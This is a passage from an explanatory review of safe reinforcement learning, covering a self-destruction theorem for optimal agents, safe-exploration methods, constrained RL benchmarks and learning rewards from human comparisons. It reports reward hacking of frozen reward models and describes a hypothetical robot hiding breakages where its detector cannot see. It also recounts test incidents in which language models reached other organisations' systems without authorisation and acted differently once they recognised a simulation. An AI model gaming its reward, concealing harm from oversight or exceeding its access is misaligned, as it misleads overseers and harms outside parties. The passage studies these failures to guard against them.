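If each trip destroys the robot with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $n$ separate trips is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem covers any event $E$, such as the robot destroying itself or burning down the flat. With probability 1, either $E$ happens or it becomes inaccessible, which means that the agent eventually has no recognisable opportunity to cause it. When $E$ is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before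 it could no longer destroy itself.

Relaxing the standard a little doesn't help. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to close the gap on average over time, so it may keep having lapses as long as they become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove nearly the same result for this kind of agent: either $E$ happens, or the agent stops having regular opportunities to cause it.

An agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion only if it accepts that it may never find the best policy. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. AIXI, an idealised agent that assigns a prior probability to every computable world and maximises expected reward, can likewise leave a possibility untested because it considers it unlikely.

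Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action early is worthwhile because it raises expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the agent then believes with probability 102/103 that it will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring and will miss the reward if it becomes available at step 101. The agent's safety therefore depends entirely on how sensible its initial beliefs were.

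An agent can also leave the exploring to someone else. Mentee, an agent that Cohen and colleagues designed, hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from doing so. Otherwise, it does what it currently believes is best. Since it has only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and possibly more.

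The researchers tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where each square held a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps.

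The person behind the Blocker must recognise a dangerous action when the agent proposes it, whereas a mentor only has to avoid such actions, and may avoid a long and complicated one simply because it would never occur to them. But the guarantee covers only exploration, and Cohen and colleagues concede that Mentee could still act disastrously on a false belief. A suitable mentor may also be hard to find. A person can show a robot how to tidy a flat, but an agent that is supposed to discover new science will need to try things that no mentor has done.

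The theorem rules out an agent that stays safe and is also guaranteed, without assumptions, to find the best behaviour in any world. To stay safe, a general agent has to leave some things untried, and it needs some basis for choosing which. This doesn't mean that a real superlearner would destroy itself, since no practical deep RL agent meets either standard of optimality and the theorem doesn't specify when the disaster would happen.

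Training in simulation might supply that basis. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to childhood, when parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. By the end of childhood, the child should know enough to tell which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

### Mistakes have to cost the agent something

A child who breaks an arm learns from the pain. When an agent breaks a vase in a simulator, the developer loses nothing, and the agent receives no penalty unless somebody has added one. An agent trained for billions of steps in worlds that reset has probably learned to try things and see what happens, because that is how it found out what works. It has had no reason to learn to check first whether it can undo an action.

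A developer can change this by penalizing the agent for mistakes in simulation. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that starts with a policy that has learned caution in this way, in a simulator or from recorded data, and keeps it available while the agent goes on learning in the real world. The cautious policy has to keep expected cost below a limit $d$ in every version of the world consistent with what the designer knows at the start. It can be slow or clumsy because it serves as a safe fallback.

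A second policy does the exploring. Before each of its actions, the software checks whether

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in this episode, and $Q_c(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the agent's world model is uncertain. If the sum of the two is below the limit, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

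The agent in effect builds its own simulator, a learned model of the world that it updates after every episode, and does most of its risky experimenting there, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have had to step in, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from that point. The exploring policy therefore does better by finding higher-reward routes that don't trigger the cautious policy. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations encourages it to collect data that will make its safety estimates less pessimistic.

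Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, SOOPER keeps expected cost within the limit in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number that the designer chooses. They also prove that the average reward lost per episode while learning shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. ActSafe lacks this second guarantee because it first explores without regard to reward and may perform poorly until that exploration ends.

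In the experiments, the researchers trained cautious policies in simulations with slightly wrong physics, then continued learning under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five tasks, and its final performance matched or beat that of every other method that stayed within the limit. In a separate test, it had to swing up a pole on a cart using only small greyscale images, with a vision network trained beforehand. It again stayed within the cost limit, and its performance was close to the best possible.

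The most persuasive test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Its cautious policy was trained in a physics simulator. Over five runs, the car learned to earn roughly twice that policy's reward and always stayed within the cost limit. This is good evidence that caution learned in simulation can carry over to a real machine when the task is narrow and the designers know what the machine must not hit.

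For the assumptions to hold for a general agent, the world's dynamics would have to be smooth, with known bounds on how abruptly outcomes can change. When the cautious policy comes from a simulator, the designer also needs a limit on how far the simulator's predictions can be from reality. Engineers can estimate such a limit for a toy car, but it is hard to see how anyone would do so for a home with toddlers and pets.

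The cautious policy also avoids only the dangers that its cost function covered. If that function didn't penalize knocking over simulated vases, the policy will knock over real ones. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem, and an agent that learns from one long stream of real experience would face that problem.

### The simulation has to be sealed

Mistakes made in training are harmless to people outside the simulation only if the simulator is cut off from real systems. A capable agent that acts through a computer can do damage through any connection its developers overlooked.

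In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but regards it as only one of several necessary layers of defence.

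These tests used language models rather than an agent trained in simulation, so the parallel is imperfect. An agent that had never read text would not understand a sentence telling it that it was in a simulation. But it would have learned all its habits where breaking things had no lasting effect, and it might apply them to anything its actions could affect.

Anthropic's follow-up is also relevant to Silver's hope of judging agents by watching them in simulation. The company recreated one of the scenarios in a real simulation and tested two newer models, which took harmful actions less often than the original model, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real-world behaviour. An agent that can tell a simulation from the real world may behave better or worse there than it would outside.

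OpenAI has since tightened containment. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company announced the cutoff in October 2026 after a series of incidents. The models now use a stored version of the web instead, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, presents sandboxed environments as the safeguard for the research stage. A model can still learn from a stored web page, and nothing it does to that page affects the real site.

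Sealing the simulator also limits what an agent can discover. Silver asked WIRED's readers to imagine a language model released into a society that believed the earth was flat. He argued that unless the model could interact with the real world, it would go on believing this however much it improved its own code. An agent sealed in a simulator that modelled a flat earth would have much the same problem. An agent can master Go in a simulator, which contains all the rules of the game, but to find out how a new drug affects patients it would have to experiment outside, where its mistakes could do real harm.

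## Do limits on expected cost keep a capable agent safe?

Many useful tasks carry some risk of harm that nobody can remove without giving up the task. A delivery van, for example, can avoid all risk of a scratch only by staying parked. Constrained RL therefore allows the agent to cause some harm, up to a limit on expected cost. This limit applies to the policy as a whole and leaves the agent to learn how to stay within it, whereas a shield blocks individual actions.

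The formal model is called a constrained Markov decision process. It adds to ordinary RL a cost $c_t$ at every step and a limit $d$. For the household robot, the cost could be 1 at each step on which it touches a vase and 0 otherwise. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect and $J_c(\pi)$ is the total cost, the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

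A designer can add further cost functions, each with its own limit.

### Why not just charge a fine?

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the robot does damage. In the flat with the vase, the direct route was worth 0.82 and the detour 0.74, so a penalty of 0.1 would make the robot take the detour. But if somebody moves the sofa and the detour grows to 50 steps, its value falls to 0.61, and the robot will take the direct route and break the vase.

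OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) makes the same point with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and is fined for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the developer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car stays within that rate.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues that a designer cannot calculate the right penalty before training. An experiment in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows how narrow the range of workable penalties can be. A simulated four-legged robot received a reward for running in a wide circle and a penalty for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

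Limits also fit the way people usually think about safety. Ray and colleagues note that below some level, reducing cost further generally doesn't make a system meaningfully safer, and a limit can be set at that level. Eckel and colleagues give the example of a heating system, where it is easier to require comfortable rooms and minimise energy use than to decide how much energy a degree of discomfort is worth.

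This is an advantage because a regulator or a customer can argue about a collision rate but hardly about a penalty weight. The designer still has to choose $d$.

### How the penalty finds its level

The most common training method combines reward and cost in a single expression called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as an adjustable fine. The algorithm improves the policy under the current fine, measures its cost, and then updates the fine with a step size $\eta$:

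$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\bigr).$$

The fine rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the robot can clear the flat in two ways. The fast policy earns 10 at a cost of 4, the slow one earns 6 at no cost, and the limit is 1. After fines, the fast policy is worth $10-4\lambda$ and the slow one 6, so the robot chooses the fast policy when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the slow one when it is above 1.

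Suppose the fine $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta = 0.1$. The fast policy's cost is 3 above the limit, so the fine rises by 0.3 per update and reaches 1.2 after four updates. The robot then switches to the slow policy, whose cost is 1 below the limit, and the fine falls by 0.1 per update until the fast policy is the better choice again. Over a long training run, the robot is fast in about one update out of four. A neural network changes more gradually, but its cost can swing above and below the limit in the same way.

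The best solution is a mixture of the two policies. A robot that is fast in a share $p$ of its runs gets an average reward of $6+4p$ and has an average cost of $4p$. The limit allows $p = 1/4$, which gives an average reward of 7.

### What an average allows

The mixture meets the limit exactly, yet in a quarter of its runs the robot does four times the permitted harm. That is acceptable if the harm is scuffed skirting boards, but if a cost of 4 means that a person is injured, the designer was wrong to limit only the expected cost.

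Ray and colleagues list stricter constraints that fit the same framework. A designer can limit the probability of a bad run, or the average cost of the worst runs. The strictest option is a worst-case constraint, which applies to every run. In the example, they would have these effects:

| What the designer requires | Largest share of fast runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 1 | 25% | 7 |
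| At most a 10% chance that a run costs more than 1 | 10% | 6.4 |
| Average cost of at most 1 in the worst tenth of runs | 2.5% | 6.1 |
| Cost of at most 1 in every run | 0% | 6 |

A per-step constraint limits the expected cost in each state separately. A limit of 1 per step would rule out the fast policy if all the damage came in one step, but would allow it if the damage were spread over four steps, one unit at a time. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe a method that trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each state. They note that, like the ordinary Lagrangian method, it has no theoretical guarantee of meeting the constraints.

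The gap between average and bad runs can be large. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs for a simulated car driving to a series of goals. Under Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the average run cost 16.75, but one run in ten cost 53 or more and one in a hundred cost at least 73. The paper's own method, which gives the agent its remaining cost budget as an extra observation, had an average cost of 0.22 and a cost of zero even at the 99th percentile. Its task score was almost as high as CPO's. A designer who wants every run to be safe may not have to give up much reward, at least on a task like this one.

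### When the agent learns faster than the fine

A multiplier that adjusts gradually can be too slow when an agent suddenly improves. Achiam and colleagues observed this in their circle task, where a four-legged robot trained with a Lagrangian method stayed roughly within its cost limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update. The penalty that had been enough before was now too low, and cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high penalty prevented violations in a simpler version of the task, but could also greatly reduce the reward.

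CPO instead calculates a new penalty at every update. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that act much like the current one and satisfy

$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr] \le d.$$

Here $A_c(s,a)$ is the expected extra cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following the current policy. The average is over states the current policy visits and actions the new policy would take there. If no nearby policy satisfies the condition, CPO uses the update only to reduce cost.

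The estimate can be wrong because a new policy will visit different states. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits how far one update may change the policy, and $\epsilon_c$ is the largest expected change in cost, in any state, from acting once as the new policy would. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_c$. If $\epsilon_c$ is just 0.1, the theorem allows the policy to exceed its limit by 140. CPO did much better than this in the experiments. It kept cost close to the limit in every task, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot.

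Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, kept the multiplier but made it react faster. They noticed that the usual update only adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. A heating controller that works this way keeps the boiler running after the room is warm, because it is still responding to the earlier cold. Engineers usually add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. The three together are known as PID control, and they give

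$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\bigr),$$

where $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the accumulated excess, and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if cost fell. The designer chooses the three weights. With $K_P$ and $K_D$ at zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

In tests with simulated robots, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high. Raising $K_I$ alone also stopped the oscillation, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term could prevent cost from overshooting the limit at all. It also slowed the approach to the limit, which would give a person watching the system more time to react.

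If one of an agent's many tasks gives rewards ten times as large as another's, it needs a penalty ten times as large. Stooke and colleagues also dealt with this problem, rescaling the cost signal so that reward and cost had comparable influence on each update. Training then went almost identically when they multiplied or divided all rewards by ten.

### Robots among hazards and vases

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to compare such methods on harder tasks. It has three simulated robots: Point, which slides and turns on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach goals, press the right buttons, or push a box to a target while avoiding danger zones, pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and fragile blocks called vases. The layout changes with every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route.

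The suite has 18 environments with hazards, and half of these environments are densely packed. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's cost. The experiments set the cost limit at 25, so a robot could make unsafe contact in 2.5% of its steps and still count as safe.

The researchers trained PPO and TRPO, two standard RL algorithms that ignored cost, as well as CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, with PPO's results set to 1. The second column shows how far the final policy's cost exceeded the limit, and the third shows the cost per step over all of training.

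| Algorithm | Reward | Excess over limit | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods more or less met the limit but lost two thirds or more of the reward. CPO exceeded the limit in nearly every environment, contradicting the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and infer that these environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues had used to tighten CPO's constraint.

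Doggo's results show that a robot can meet a cost limit without being useful. Without constraints, Doggo learned to walk and reach goals, but with the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO it earned 0% and 5% of unconstrained PPO's reward. Dense hazards had a similar effect across all three robots, cutting TRPO-Lagrangian's share of that reward from 51% to 15%. A home contains more kinds of hazard than any of these arenas, so a general agent might comply by doing very little. A better learner might equally find routes that are both safe and productive, which is one way greater capability should help.

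Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got more mixed results with the successor suite, *Safety-Gymnasium*. They tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments, including some with several agents. On 20 navigation tasks for a single robot, PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on 14, the PID version on 9 and CPO on 8. In 6 of its 14 successes, PPO-Lagrangian earned less than a tenth of unconstrained PPO's reward. All three methods did better on six tasks where the only safety requirement was to keep below a speed limit. CPO and the PID version met the cost limit on all six, and PPO-Lagrangian on five.

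Results also depended on how the same algorithm was programmed. When the point robot had to reach goals, PPO-Lagrangian ended at 1.5 times the limit in Ji and colleagues' code and at 0.77 times the limit in OpenAI's. A developer therefore cannot infer from the choice of algorithm alone that an agent will keep to its limit.

Researchers were still using these tasks in 2026. A leaderboard on the benchmark site Wizwand, *Continuous Control on Safety-Gymnasium SafetyPointGoal1 (generalization)*, lists results from April of that year for the same point robot. CPO-FOAM, a new variant of CPO, achieved both the highest reward, 24.5, and the lowest cost, 8.5. Ordinary CPO earned a reward of 17.4 at a cost of 24.5, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 18.5 at a cost of 38.4. The site's table for the car, *Continuous Control on Safety-Gymnasium SafetyCarGoal1 (generalization)*, ranks the methods by cost in the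 same order. The algorithms are still improving, but the tasks date from 2019, and results on them provide little evidence about agents with much broader abilities.

### Harm too rare to measure

The optimisation itself should scale well. A Lagrangian method adds one number for each constraint and, usually, one network to predict future cost, whether the simulated world is an arena or a city. CPO is more cumbersome because it has to account for how every parameter affects the policy's behaviour, but Achiam and colleagues approximated this for networks with thousands of parameters.

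Estimating the expected cost is a greater difficulty. In Safety Gym, each update for the Point and Car robots used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. Suppose a robot starts a fire in one episode out of a thousand, and the designer has set the cost of a fire at 50,000. The expected cost is 50 per episode, twice the limit of 25. Yet about 97% of updates will contain no fire. If nothing else goes wrong in those episodes, the algorithm will measure a cost of zero and lower the penalty. A much rarer disaster might never occur in training, and the measured cost would then stay within any limit.

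Larger batches would help the algorithm account for fires in a simulator, where they do no damage. In the real world, the agent would have to cause fires before the algorithm could count them. The average cost also depends on the agent's environment, so a policy that meets its limit in simulated flats may exceed it in a real flat with more vases. The multiplier can protect against this only if the agent keeps training and someone keeps measuring the cost.

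### Who writes the cost function?

Every result so far relied on a simulator that recorded each unsafe contact, and the designers decided which contacts counted as unsafe. In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, the arena contains a vase, but hitting it doesn't count toward the cost limit, so no algorithm in the suite would have protected the vase, however well it enforced that limit.

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained RL only moves the alignment problem (getting an agent to do what its user intends) from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do is still useful. A reward for assembling one product is little help in teaching an agent to assemble another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both jobs. They also suggest learning the cost function from human judgments.

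The reply is convincing about reuse, because a general agent will have many tasks and nobody wants to restate the same prohibitions for each. It does less to address the worry about omissions, since a reusable list can have the same gap in every task.

As with the Blocker's errors, a more capable agent is likely to find such gaps sooner. Suppose the robot's vase detector misses breakages behind the sofa. The robot gains reward by taking shortcuts there, and the measured cost stays within the limit. The algorithm then does not raise the fine, and if the robot was previously over the limit, moving its breakages behind the sofa will even lower the fine. Penalizing only the shortcuts an agent reveals could likewise teach it to hide them rather than stop taking them.

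Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, tried to learn the cost function instead of writing it. An evaluator watches a recording of the agent, divided into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. A network then learns to classify individual steps. Each step takes the label of its segment, so a harmless step is sometimes labelled unsafe because something bad happened shortly before or after it. With enough recordings, the network should learn that harmless steps also appear in safe segments. It classifies a step as unsafe if that step has appeared more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

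Suppose the robot tends to break things soon after passing through the kitchen doorway, so the doorway appears in 50 unsafe segments and only 30 safe ones. The network will wrongly count the doorway as dangerous. Chirra and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, all the network's errors are cautious like this one, so a policy that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. The proof assumes that the evaluator has labelled examples of every situation the agent can reach, which is the assumption most likely to fail for a general agent in an open world.

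To reduce the evaluator's work, the method selects only recordings that contain enough unfamiliar situations for review. The evaluator has fewer recordings to review as the agent's behaviour becomes familiar, so the method suits an agent that settles into a routine better than one that keeps exploring.

In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, agents trained with the learned cost function achieved at least about 80% of the performance of the best run with the true one. On the goal task, for example, with a cost limit of 40, the point robot earned a reward of 24.65 at a cost of 35 with the learned function, compared with 26.16 at a cost of 34 with the true one. A four-legged robot trained on the same task with the cost function learned from the point robot incurred a cost of 37, compared with 41 for one trained with the true cost. This supports the idea that prohibitions carry over from one agent to another,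 although neither four-legged robot earned a reward above 1.5.

In these experiments, a script with access to the true cost function supplied the labels instead of a person. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback would be noisier. The script had to label every step separately in the goal and pushing tasks, because the obstacles were small and contact was brief, and in the driving tasks, because an untrained agent was so dangerous that any longer segment would have been unsafe. A person would find step-by-step labelling very laborious, and could only label harm that they noticed.

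## Can people teach an agent its goal by comparing short clips?

A cost function specifies what the robot must not do, but the designer still has to write a reward for what it should do. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write one. "Tidy the flat", for example, has no obvious formula in terms of camera pixels and joint angles. But most people could watch two short clips of the robot at work and pick the better one.

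Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned people's comparisons of short clips into a reward. They wanted a method for tasks in which a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human's.

### From comparisons to a reward

Three processes run at the same time:

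1. The agent acts in its world, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible. The reward comes from the reward model, because the agent never receives the true one.
2. Software cuts pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair.
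3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the first process uses the updated model.

The reward model has to turn choices between clips into a number for each step. It does so with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the Elo rating system in chess. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards of the two clips, each summed over all steps, then

$$P(\text{person prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

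If the network predicts rewards of 2 and 1 for two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made more probable. Suppose it predicts equal rewards for two clips, and the person prefers the one in which the robot drives around the vase. Training then raises the predicted reward for the steps in that clip and lowers it for the steps in the other. A single comparison doesn't show that the vase was the reason, but after hundreds of comparisons, many of the rejected clips will include a broken vase.

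People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which reduces the 73% to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or 71%. This assumption matters more when the clips' predicted rewards are far apart. If they are 10 and 0, it raises the predicted chance that the person chooses the worse clip from 1 in 22,000 to 5%. Without it, one slip could badly distort the model.

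The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward at every step doesn't change its predictions for clips of equal length. For this reason, the software rescales the rewards before the agent uses them. A comparison therefore shows which clip is better but not whether either is acceptable. Someone who has to choose between a robot that breaks one vase and a robot that breaks two will pick the first, and the recorded answer won't show that neither was acceptable.

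The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, and the agent's reward is the average of their outputs. To choose which pairs of clips to show the person, the software draws ten times as many as it needs and keeps those on which the networks' predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

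### What a few hours of judgment achieved

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary RL with the true reward. Contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so each task took less than an hour of their time. When a script instead generated 1,400 comparisons from the true reward, the agents did slightly better than those trained directly on that reward. This is probably because the reward model also assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward, which made learning easier.

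The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents learned a good deal in most of them, but they never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on the game's score. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, whereas an agent trained on the score has to overtake by chance before it learns anything.

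Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviour for which they had no reward function. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright by making 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

People saw less than 1% of what the agents did. In the Atari games, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 of the 50 million steps. The comparisons for one game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for computing, so human labour is a smaller obstacle here than it was for the Blocker. Labelling the same share of AdA's 100 billion training steps would take 11 million comparisons, or about 12,000 hours at four seconds each. A company with a billion dollars could easily pay for that. But AdA's training pool held 25 billion tasks, so there would be only about one comparison for every 2,000 tasks, and the reward model would have to generalise correctly to all the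 others.

### When the agent finds the reward model's errors

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In a test on Pong, with a script supplying the comparisons, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The comparisons covered only play from the start of training, so the reward model captured only part of what makes good Pong.

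Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, studied such failures more closely. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them supplied by a script with access to the game score. Without the recordings, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because an agent that explores at random in these games rarely does anything worth preferring. The combined method beat imitation alone in seven of nine games and outplayed people in Pong and Enduro.

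The researchers then froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used each to train a new agent from scratch. This did not significantly improve performance in any game, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes in the reward model, and their predicted reward rose dramatically while their actual score collapsed.

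Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When labelling continued during training, the exploit soon appeared in the clips, the annotator marked it down, and the next version of the reward model no longer rewarded it. This is an advantage over a hand-written reward, which stays wrong until somebody rewrites it. But correction works only if the annotator recognises the exploit on sight and the exploit does no serious harm first. The second condition holds in a simulator. An agent that keeps learning in the real world would need people to judge it for as long as it learns.

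Annotators also introduced errors. They favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant to encourage exploration, but they created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated a fruitless movement because the movement itself had become rewarding. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators penalized the agent for dying, although the game's score does not. That is a mistake if the aim is a high score, but a household robot's owner might well prefer the annotators' version of the goal.

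### Human judgment in 3D worlds

Atari games show the whole scene from above or from the side, whereas a robot in a flat sees the world from where it stands. Two groups of researchers have tested reward learning in 3D worlds with a first-person view, but both replaced clip comparisons with other forms of human judgment.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, wanted an agent to learn what was dangerous without doing anything dangerous. They used a method called ReQueST in an arena with three apples, one of them behind a gate. Twenty contractors first steered through the arena for 160 hours in total and were told to explore widely but stay out of danger. A network learned from these recordings to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions, so it could serve as a simulator without anyone having to program one.

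One contractor then watched short clips generated by this network and drew a curve for each one, showing how well things were going at every moment. After 500 of these reward sketches, the software searched for generated clips that the reward model scored especially high or low, and the contractor sketched 200 more. This second round exposed flaws in the reward model before an agent could exploit them. The sketching took 10 hours in total, and performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches.

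In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. A standard RL agent learned to eat all three apples, but it fell more than 900 times first, even in the best case. The ReQueST agent ate two on average, but its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them accidents by contractors during recording.

In another version, the size of the standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks on the floor. This agent pushed the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because its reward came from the reward model and contractors had marked contact with the blocks as bad.

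The arena was still a small environment, and the method relied on a hand-written bonus that rewarded the agent when an apple disappeared at close range. From the sketches alone, the agent would have learned to stand beside an apple forever. Planning 15 seconds of behaviour took about 15 minutes on 50 machines. Rahtz and colleagues also point out that some dangers arise without warning, so there are few nearly unsafe moments for a person to mark. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go.

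Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) worked on a much larger scale at DeepMind in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their agent lived in the Playhouse, a simulated home where a person asked it questions or gave it instructions, such as to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. They found whole interactions too different to compare. If one recording shows the agent stacking blocks and another shows it answering a question about a lamp, which went better is hard to judge.

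They asked people to mark moments within one recording at which the agent made progress or went wrong. If a person marks progress between two moments, the later one counts as preferred to the earlier one, and a version of the Bradley-Terry formula applies. The trained network estimates the utility $U(x_t)$ of everything seen up to step $t$, and the agent's reward is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t).$$

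The rewards over an episode add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. So repeatedly picking up a cup and putting it down earns no net reward, provided the model gives the scene the same score each time. This kind of reward would have stopped the gridworld agents from shuttling back and forth over one tile in the boat race.

The team collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, about 30,000 hours of play. In live sessions, people judged that the trained agent succeeded 89% of the time, which was 93% of the success rate of human players in the same role. On one scripted test, placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as an agent trained only by imitation. Agents trained on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but poorly with people, whose requests were more varied.

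These results show that human judgments can train an agent in a rich simulated world, but the agent did not learn from scratch. It first learned by imitating recordings of people and kept imitating them throughout RL training, which kept its behaviour close to what the judges had seen. Abramson and colleagues call their reward model local, meaning that its scores are useful only near the current policy. An agent that discovers its own ways of doing things would quickly move outside that range, and people would have to judge its new behaviour.

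### Getting more from each comparison

A simulator can start two attempts from the same state, which avoids the problem of comparing unlike recordings. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulated off-road vehicle. In each of 350 comparisons, both clips had the same start, goal and obstacles. People also gave reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and the reward model learned to predict both the preferences and the reasons.

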